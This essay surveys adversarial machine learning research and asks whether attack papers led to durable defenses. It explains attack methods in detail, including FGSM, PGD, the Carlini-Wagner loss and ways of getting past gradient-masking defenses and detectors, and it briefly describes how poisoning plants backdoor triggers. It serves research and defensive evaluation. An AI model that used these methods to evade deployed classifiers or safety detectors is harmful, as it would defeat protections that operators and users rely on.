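# Has publishing attacks on machine learning improved defenses?

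## What an attack paper does and what would count as better defenses

Adversarial machine learning studies how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail, and how to protect them. These systems learn their behavior from examples, such as labeled photographs, old emails or text from the web, rather than following rules that a person wrote, as ordinary programs do. This exposes them to kinds of manipulation that ordinary programs don't face. Much of the field's output is attack papers, whose main result is a way to make a machine learning system fail or leak information. Researchers have published them since at least 2004.

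The usual justification for publishing an attack is that exposing a weakness leads to a better defense. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, an early paper on evading spam filters, granted that solving spammers' problems for them "may seem counterproductive", but believed that learning the weaknesses of current filters "is the only way to fix them in the future". Testing that belief requires checking both whether a later defense lasted and whether the attack paper contributed to it, because a defense that follows the paper can fail within months, and one that lasts for decades may owe nothing to it.

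### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a stop sign altered so that a vision model misreads it. Goodfellow, who coined the term, adds that the alteration need not be small. He also counts a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he went looking for a scene that would fool the model.

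Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one stigmatized disease and lets outsiders query it. Someone who already knows a neighbor's age, weight and test results may be able to tell from the model's answers that the neighbor's record was in the training data, and so learn the diagnosis even though the hospital never released any names.

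A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. For example, a face recognition system at an office door might work normally but also admit any stranger wearing one particular pair of glasses. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), the report of a research seminar, explains that the attacker adds training samples that contain the trigger and labels them with the answer the attacker wants, so the model learns to link the trigger strongly to that answer. The model still handles inputs without the trigger correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

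A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant to block. For example, a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the user rephrases it, and the chatbot complies.

These attacks happen at different times, and defenders need different tools for each. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In slides on it, Vassilev points out that attackers can reach a model at every stage from design to everyday use.

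### Threat models and access

A claim that a system is secure or broken means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a defense is often either impossible or trivial to refute. No defense could withstand an attacker with no limits, who could rewrite the model's memory or replace the picture with a different one.

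The most common threat model for images limits how much an attacker may change the image. Given an image x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, the attacker succeeds by finding any image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε that the model misclassifies. If D is the largest change to any single pixel, then ε is the most the attacker may change each pixel. If researchers claim that a defense works within one limit and an attack succeeds outside it, Carlini and colleagues regard the attack as useful research but not as a break, since it doesn't contradict the claim.

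The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can see only its inputs and outputs. Many cases fall in between. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs and therefore roughly what data went into it.

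Researchers generally test defenses against white-box attackers, following a principle from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), designers should assume that the enemy knows how the mechanism works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that an attacker should be assumed, at a minimum, to know the model's architecture and training algorithm and to be able to query it. A defense that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but a defense that holds against a black-box attacker may fail against a white-box one. White-box testing is harsher than what most real attackers could do to a model kept on a company's own servers, but attackers do have white-box access when a company releases its model for download.

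What publishing an attack can achieve also depends on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. Goodfellow observes that if the attacker commits first, the defender trains on the attack and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defense and design an attack specifically against it, called an adaptive attack. Goodfellow calls this second case extremely difficult and the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Publishing an attack puts defenders in the easier first case, but only for that attack. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict their surroundings, accordingly classifies any study that tests one fixed manipulation against one fixed defense as non-adaptive. It holds that such a study cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defense.

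### How publication can help, and how it can harm

The simplest benefit comes when someone demonstrates a flaw in a product and its maker fixes it. This requires a maker who is able to act and a flaw narrow enough to remove. The general tendency of image classifiers to misread altered pictures doesn't meet these conditions, because it isn't limited to one vendor's product and there is no patch for it.

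An attack can also show that a defense does not work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner demonstrated attacks on seven defenses in a single paper, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have bypassed over 50 defenses published at leading machine learning venues. Such papers lead people to stop relying on protection they never had and other researchers to stop building on it, although they don't immediately make any system safer. The 2025 paper expresses doubt that this checking will carry over to large language models, because breaking a defense on a very large model takes so much computing time that many outsiders will lack the means or the incentive to try.

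Some attacks become tools for defenders. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and his doctoral adviser published an attack on image classifiers based on gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train neural networks by reducing their error step by step. Carlini (2022), *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, considers that choice the main thing the paper got right. Rival attacks of the time relied on clever one-off tricks. They fooled undefended models well enough but were exceptionally hard to adapt to defended ones, so researchers could not use them to measure whether a defense worked. Defenders can use a strong general attack to test a defense, and also to generate altered inputs for training their models.

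The last benefit is precision. Once an attack paper fixes D and ε, "no image within ε of this one changes the model's answer" becomes a mathematical statement that someone might prove. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They defend it because its clarity makes principled work possible, and because a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail harder ones. Privacy researchers have a comparable statement in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation outputs. Jailbreak researchers do not, because "harmful help" has no mathematical definition. *Position* (2025) declares in its subtitle that work on attacking and defending language models "is not making any progress", and attributes this partly to problems becoming less clearly defined.

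However, criminals might use the attacks that researchers publish, and researchers themselves worry about this. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read 91 papers on attacks and defenses from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which had begun requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Of the 88 papers that included such a statement, 23 named a security harm, most often that adversaries might use the published attack, and 43 named no negative impact. These counts show what researchers expected and don't measure how often anyone has misused a published attack.

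Publishing an attack can also do less visible harm by giving attackers a head start. Even if no criminal can profit from the attack today, its method may work on future systems. For instance, adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model is likely to fool another that someone else trained. Attackers can therefore develop the input on their own model and then use it against a target whose parameters they can't access.

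Attack papers also displace other work, and some of the field's best-trained people may have spent years on attacks that nobody was going to carry out. Goodfellow calls the small-budget image game a "toy" and says it is not a current, applied security problem, though it may be valuable for basic research. In the seminar report by Biggio and colleagues, Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor blame the pressure to publish for a literature that favors quantity over quality. They also observe that leading papers on poisoning rely on unrealistic assumptions or do not scale to production systems.

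### The yardstick

A new defense counts as better only if it withstands adaptive attacks, someone deploys it, its drawbacks are acceptable, and it would not have been developed without published attacks.

Survival is the hardest to establish, because robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal". The defender has to show that no attack works, but in practice can only report that capable people tried and failed. The evidence is therefore the time and effort that attackers have spent. Here, a durable defense is one that still gives a measurable part of its claimed protection after strong attackers have studied it for years, a standard deliberately lower than perfection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing these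 rates across threat models, since a backdoor that fires on command and a patch that only degrades performance pose different risks. It is less clear whether slowing an attacker down counts as protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for an academic benchmark, but a company that can watch for repeated attempts and close accounts might reasonably care about a delay, if it is long enough.

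A defense protects people only if model owners use it, and its drawbacks explain much of why they don't. Strong defenses for image classifiers, for example, tend to cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures. For one such defense on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, Goodfellow calculates that the defended model is the better choice only if its owner expects attackers to supply at least about 7.1% of its inputs. Most owners presumably expect far fewer. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on accuracy against one particular attack, and a better attack could lower the accuracy of either model.

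"Better" here also means better for whoever runs the system. Albert and colleagues found that 62 of the 88 impact statements treated robustness as an end in itself, regardless of what the system was for. People who alter their photographs to avoid facial recognition are attackers in the technical sense, and a durable defense would harm them.

Nobody can observe whether a defense would have come anyway, because there is no parallel field in which researchers found the same attacks and kept quiet. A company's own testers may have found a flaw before the paper appeared, in which case publication did not cause the fix that followed, and outsiders will seldom learn of it. Several people also often make the same discovery at once. By Goodfellow's account, two groups discovered gradient-based attacks on neural networks at roughly the same time. Battista Biggio's group published earlier in 2013,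 and Christian Szegedy's followed late that year with work that an email dates as far back as 2012. Carlini writes of his 2017 paper, by his count the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference, that without him "someone else would have done it just as well".

That is good evidence that single papers are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that the practice of publishing is, since the people who would have made the same discoveries were reading the same published research. Carlini himself thinks his timing was lucky, because just enough was already known to make the next ideas easy. If a defender would have found a flaw without the paper, an attacker might have too, so the paper deserves less blame as well as less credit.

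We have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a vendor left a flaw alone for years and then fixed it within days of a disclosure, whether the designers of a defense based it on a published attack, and whether criminals used a technique before researchers described it. It also helps to look at fields where attackers revealed their methods simply by using them.

### Spam filters and the work before 2013

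Email spam is such a field. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes a contest that was well under way before the attack literature began. Early spam had predictable subject lines in capitals, and simple filters caught it. Spammers then broke up telltale words with stray punctuation and bogus formatting codes. Some filters responded by removing these and counting them as further evidence of spam. Biggio and Roli describe a similar contest from 2005 on, when spammers began putting their text inside images. Defenders matched known spam images and used software to read the text in new ones. Spammers added visual noise to defeat that software, and defenders turned to filters that learned from the look of the image.

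Defenders can improve without attack papers by studying what attackers send them, but they learn late, after the spam has reached its readers. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate attacks before deployment. Their recommendation is the strongest argument for attack research in this period, although a company could do much of that work in private.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which Biggio and Roli regard as the field's first paper, treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the smallest changes that get a message through, and the filter adjusts for them. On a test collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary filter missed 94. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to counter this attack missed 93, one fewer than the ordinary filter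 missed without the attack.

The recovery looks complete, but the test was not adaptive, because the simulated spammer assumed that the filter was unaware of the attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, they never reached a stable state. Words that looked innocent in one round looked suspicious in the next, after spammers had overused them, and innocent again once spammers dropped them. The anticipating filter still beat the ordinary one in every round. All of these tests used stored email collections, not a live mail service.

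Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers cannot see inside a filter, and built a black-box version of the attack. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker only a word list and the ability to see which test messages got through. In more than half of the runs where the attack found a starting point, it disguised a message with changes within 17% of the theoretical minimum. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek hoped the work would lead to filters that are provably hard to attack.

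Attacks soon got ahead of defenses. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by whether they corrupt training or only probe the finished system, whether they let bad inputs through or make the system unusable, and how narrowly they aim. It described its own proposed defenses as speculative. The taxonomy lasted, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) extended it to cover privacy.

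Researchers had also begun to study attacks that differed from what attackers were doing. Huang and colleagues knew that real spammers mostly disguised their messages, but found poisoning "more compelling". They showed that emails full of ordinary words could make the SpamBayes filter block legitimate mail, even when those emails were a small percentage of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended poisoning to another popular type of classifier. It assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which the paper calls generally unrealistic but defends as a worst case.

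Later researchers overlooked much of this work. Biggio and Roli complain that those who took up adversarial examples after 2014, with more than 150 papers in two years, kept rediscovering phenomena that earlier papers had already explored. Carlini admits that he had read none of the early papers when he wrote his own. He doubts that reading them would have changed much, because the problems of deep networks were different enough to need new approaches.

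## Attacks on image classifiers and the defenses they disproved

From 2013 on, most attack research moved to deep neural networks, especially those that classify images. Over the following decade, researchers proposed many defenses for these classifiers. Others attacked those defenses with full knowledge of how they worked, and nearly all the ones they examined failed.

### How an attacker finds the altered image

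Gradient descent lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. At each step, engineers calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss. An attacker with white-box access can instead calculate the gradient for a picture's pixels to find which to brighten and which to darken to make the model's answer worse.

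The groups around Biggio and Szegedy, who published in 2013, both searched for altered images in many small steps. Szegedy's group started from an image x and a wrong label of their choosing, and looked for the altered image x′ that minimizes

c·‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′)

while every pixel stays between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first term measures how much the picture has changed. The second measures how far the model still is from giving the chosen wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The group solved the problem for many values of c and kept the closest image that worked. In one of their examples, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces, the classifier AlexNet takes a picture of a dog for an ostrich. The method was reliable but slow.

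Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. Suppose three pixels have values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 and gradients 0.9, −0.2 and 0.05, and ε is 0.01. The signs are +1, −1 and +1, so the altered pixels are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.81. Every pixel changes by the full ε, even the third, which has little effect on the loss by itself.

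The small changes matter because they add up. A very simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and sum the results into a score. If the picture has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.02 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by 2, enough to turn a lead of 1.5 for the right answer into a deficit of 0.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

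Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple sum to share its weakness. Earlier explanations had blamed the opposite property, an extreme nonlinearity that left "blind spots" in what the network had learned. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can record, the one-step method produced the field's best-known picture, a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. On MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

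Alexey Kurakin and colleagues then split the single step into many smaller ones. After each step, the attacker pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Researchers usually call this family of attacks projected gradient descent. Iterating helps greatly when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported that on ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target labels, the one-step method succeeded 2% of the time and the iterated version 99%. Stopping the one-step method is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

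That paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, is the one whose general method Carlini later considered its main merit. It returned to Szegedy's formula and changed the second term. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If Z_i is the logit for label i and t is the label the attacker wants, the Carlini and Wagner attack minimizes

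‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. It is positive until the attack succeeds, and κ sets how far the target's score must then exceed the others. A high κ produces images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of this second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the one earlier papers had suggested most often, so a defender who followed those papers would have tested with a weaker attack than necessary.

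### Defensive distillation

The paper's main case study was defensive distillation, at the time one of the few defenses that seemed to offer strong protection. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had reported that it cut the attack success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The defender trains one network and uses it to label the training images with probabilities, so a handwritten 7 might be labeled 80% seven and 20% one. A second network of the same size then learns from these labels. This was meant to make the second network fit the training data less rigidly and have fewer blind spots.

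Both networks train with a softmax function that divides every logit by a high "temperature" T before turning it into a probability. When T is 100, the second network must learn logits about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers. The defender sets T back to 1 after training, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits' average combined size at 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The softmax function turns logits this large into a probability of almost exactly 1 for one label and almost exactly 0 for the rest. The gradient becomes so small that a computer storing it as a 32-bit number rounds it to zero, which leaves the usual attacks with no direction to follow.

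Papernot and colleagues had noticed that the defense shrank the gradients, by a factor of 10³⁰, and offered this as the reason it worked. The smaller gradients made the earlier attacks fail but did not make the network harder to fool. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the logits directly, before the rounding happens. It succeeded on every image they tried, with changes about as small as an undefended network required. Szegedy's older method would also have worked if the attacker had divided the logits by T again. The one-step method still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

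### Ten ways to detect an altered image

Because altered images had proved hard to classify correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

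Defenses often did far worse against attackers who knew about them than against attackers who didn't. One detector added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a network that read the ten digits, and trained it on altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When the attacker targeted the network with the added label, every attack succeeded and needed only 10% more change to the picture. Another detector tested whether an image resembled the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, it rated the altered image as more natural than the original 80% of the time.

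The most effective detector used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. It ran the network repeatedly on the same picture and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that gradient descent worked badly on their formula, rewrote it to average over several random versions of the network, and reached 98% success. The new attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as before, though people still couldn't see the changes. A less persistent evaluator might have stopped after the first attack and published the 60% detection rate as evidence of security.

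Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction for future work. Within a year, researchers had broken two more defenses that relied on it.

### Obfuscated gradients

In early 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, had 13 papers on defenses. Nine of them claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defenses withstood white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested all nine. Seven relied on what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied attackers a useful gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. This is better evidence than most about how often defenses failed, because the three researchers tested every defense of one kind from one conference instead of picking those that looked weak.

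A defense can block the usual attack without making the model more robust. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5. Since such a tiny change doesn't affect the output, the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient never changes the image. But a pixel at 0.549 needs to rise by only 0.002 to be rounded to 0.6. Misclassified images still exist close to the original, but the gradient doesn't help the attacker find them.

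The attacker can recover those directions. The attacker runs the picture through the real defense, including the rounding, to get the model's output, but calculates the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. The rounded picture looks much like the original, so the gradient is only slightly wrong and is good enough to follow over many steps. The three researchers called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and it works for many operations that have no usable gradient.

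Defenses can also obstruct the gradient with randomness. If the model resizes each picture by a random amount, a gradient calculated for one size may be misleading for the next. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This reduced one such model's accuracy to zero, although its designers had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible". Other defenses clean up the picture through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can approximate the chain with something simpler, or search only among pictures that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

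The table compares the accuracy that some of the designers reported under their own attacks with the accuracy that remained under the adaptive ones.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy in designers' test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel as a row of on/off values | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains the model on altered images | 80% | 30% |
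| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The rows cover different image datasets and different limits on the attacker, so they can't be ranked against each other. Defense-GAN, the one defense that was only partly broken, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued that a perfect version would have kept none, and that flaws in the real one happened to hinder the attack.

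The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which means training a model on altered images with their correct labels. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept only 30% under the better attack, though its published figure was 80%. Adding the encoding had therefore made the model weaker, apparently because the model had trained against a weak attack. This is a strong argument for publishing attacks that break defenses, since without them the field would have ranked these defenses in the wrong order.

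The failures also undermined the theories behind the defenses. Defensive distillation was meant to remove the blind spots of an overly nonlinear network, while thermometer encoding was meant to break up the excessive linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Each defense had seemed to support its theory, but much of its apparent success came from obstructing the attacker's gradient.

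Careful readers could have spotted some of these flaws before the defenses were broken. A white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one, yet the thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack and 67% against a black-box attack using images generated on another model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* listed this as a warning sign, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that finds adversarial images when gradient-based attacks don't, and attacks that fail even with no limit on how much they can change the image.

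### Better tests

In 2019, Carlini and a larger group wrote detailed guidelines for evaluating defenses. A year later he, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry spent two months testing thirteen newer defenses to see whether things had improved. They broke all thirteen. They had chosen defenses that looked interesting, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but the papers had passed peer review and were not obscure.

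Carlini (2020) expected the answer to *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* to be "undeniably" yes, but ended the essay without an answer. He saw progress in how people tested defenses. Ten of the thirteen papers had attempted an adaptive attack, whereas earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. But the attempts were too weak, and the defenses failed for the same reason as in 2018, which worried him. Several papers argued at length that their defenses did more than obstruct gradient descent, but none of those defenses did.

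When Carlini and Wagner made their recommendations for evaluating defenses in 2017, they remarked that most of the papers they had tested followed none of them. By 2020, defense papers were expected to include an adaptive attack. This shift is the clearest sign that attack papers changed what defenders do, but it did not by itself produce defenses that worked.

Some researchers responded by making the test depend less on the defender's skill. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. One uses only the model's outputs, so it works even without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Designers who lack the skill or motivation to attack their own defenses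 can now run a respectable first test with a few lines of code.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began the same year, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and don't run an optimization procedure while classifying. These rules exclude the main sources of obfuscated gradients that the 2018 paper had identified. The leaderboard gave researchers a shared record of how well defenses had withstood attack. Nearly all of its leading entries use some form of adversarial training.

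AutoAttack uses the same four methods on every model, so it isn't an adaptive attack, and a defense could pass it by resisting those four specifically. RobustBench partly makes up for this by accepting results from stronger attacks that outsiders design for a particular model. Even a good score is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a later attack may lower that limit.

### Why similar defenses kept returning

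Carlini's essay gives three reasons why weak evaluations persisted. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people trained to make models work rather than make them fail. Each of the big machine learning conferences was also receiving fifty to a hundred defense papers, and reviewers with the right experience were scarce, so some papers were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't judge them. The third reason, probably the hardest to fix, is that someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

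Carlini also blamed reviewers for demanding too much. By his account, they accepted only papers that claimed high accuracy under every threat model and rejected those that made narrower claims. He would have preferred small, true advances to "groundbreaking" ones that were false.

Some reviewers had absorbed little of this by 2024, when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defense called Sabre. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.5. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that this is impossible. The attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every image into the same gray square, and no model can then pick the right one of ten digits more than about 10% of the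 time. The Sabre paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The authors added a component that their paper had not described, and he broke the new version by changing one line again. He broke a third version the same way. The first two false results both came from misusing the approximation technique from 2018, which is the field's standard tool for avoiding such results. The code first applied it where it should not have and then left it out where it was needed. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's technical account of the case, adds that the authors had run many nearly identical attacks but no adaptive one.

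The attack papers reduced false confidence in defenses, though mostly among researchers, since the defenses they broke were largely research code tested on small images. They also provided methods for distinguishing weak defenses from better ones, which is very useful because the published results had been so misleading. Their effect on the number of good defenses is much harder to see. Apart from adversarial training, few of the ideas tested here kept a useful part of their claimed protection, and in 2025 defenses for language models were again confidently presented and quickly broken.

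Even the successes were modest by the standards of computer security. In a talk, Carlini (2019) borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers design a cipher so that an attack has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, and they consider it broken if someone raises that chance to 1 in 2¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defense that stops half of all attacks counts as good, and people call it broken only when every attack succeeds. Carlini likened the state of the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon laid its mathematical foundations in the 1940s.

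Much of the checking has also depended on a few people. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and spent, by his own estimate, nearly a quarter of his life doing so. He thought hundreds of other people, perhaps thousands, could do the same work, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense at a top security conference before he did.

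## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training and certified robustness are the two kinds of defense for image classifiers that have lasted. The best-known version of adversarial training has lost very little of its measured protection since 2017. Certified robustness relies on a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's classification. Both protect mainly against small changes to a picture, and critics argue that few real attackers would limit themselves to those.

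### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the defense that kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 tests. They began by writing down what a robust model should achieve:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ is the network's parameters, x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over all pictures. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The inner "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for a given picture. The outer "min" means that training adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. If the result were close to zero, hardly any allowed attack would succeed.

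Mądry and colleagues write that finding the worst δ is "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network", so they put an attack inside the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 255, they set ε to 8. At every training step, they run projected gradient descent on a batch of photographs, in seven steps of size 2, to raise the loss. They then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using the correct labels. The next training step attacks the updated network, so the attack adapts as the defense changes.

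Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization, gives some support for this procedure. Under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst-case picture can be used to adjust the parameters to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet those conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training is only as effective as the attack used to generate its training images. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack at large ε, the networks learned to handle the images that attack produced but had no resistance to the iterated attack. A stronger attack might likewise have defeated networks trained against the iterated one. To check, the researchers started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered images, but nearly all of them raised the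 loss by about the same amount, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The network also had to be large, because a small one trained this way assigned every picture the same label.

The large network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. RobustBench now lists its accuracy under attack as 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. This is the clearest case of a durable defense for image classifiers, although it has only ever given partial protection.

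### Slow gains at high cost

The next table shows some of the best results on RobustBench since then, all for CIFAR-10 and attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8/255. An undefended network on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of ordinary photographs right and none under attack.

| Year | Main change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against an iterated attack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
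| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 15 points in the first two years and by 14 in the next five. The later gains came largely from more data and computing power. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and the 2024 model learned from 6,000 times as many synthetic ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built that model, report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Training their network, which sorts thumbnail-sized photographs into ten categories, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

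They also trained many smaller networks and measured how robustness grows with model size, data quantity and data quality. They extrapolate from these results to predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. A better training method could change this forecast.

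Part of the remaining gap comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from this small study that humans would also score only about 90%. In the other cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The limit of 8/255 is supposed to keep a picture's content intact, but attacks on a robust model sometimes change the content while staying within it.

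*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modified the 2024 model with a component that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench also lists the result of a stronger test, which used the approximation technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. Accuracy in that test was 73.10%, lower than that of the model without the component.

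Wu, Song and colleagues' 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used a different network design and reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% ordinary accuracy. RobustBench doesn't list their model, and AutoAttack alone is not an adaptive test. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on CIFAR-10.

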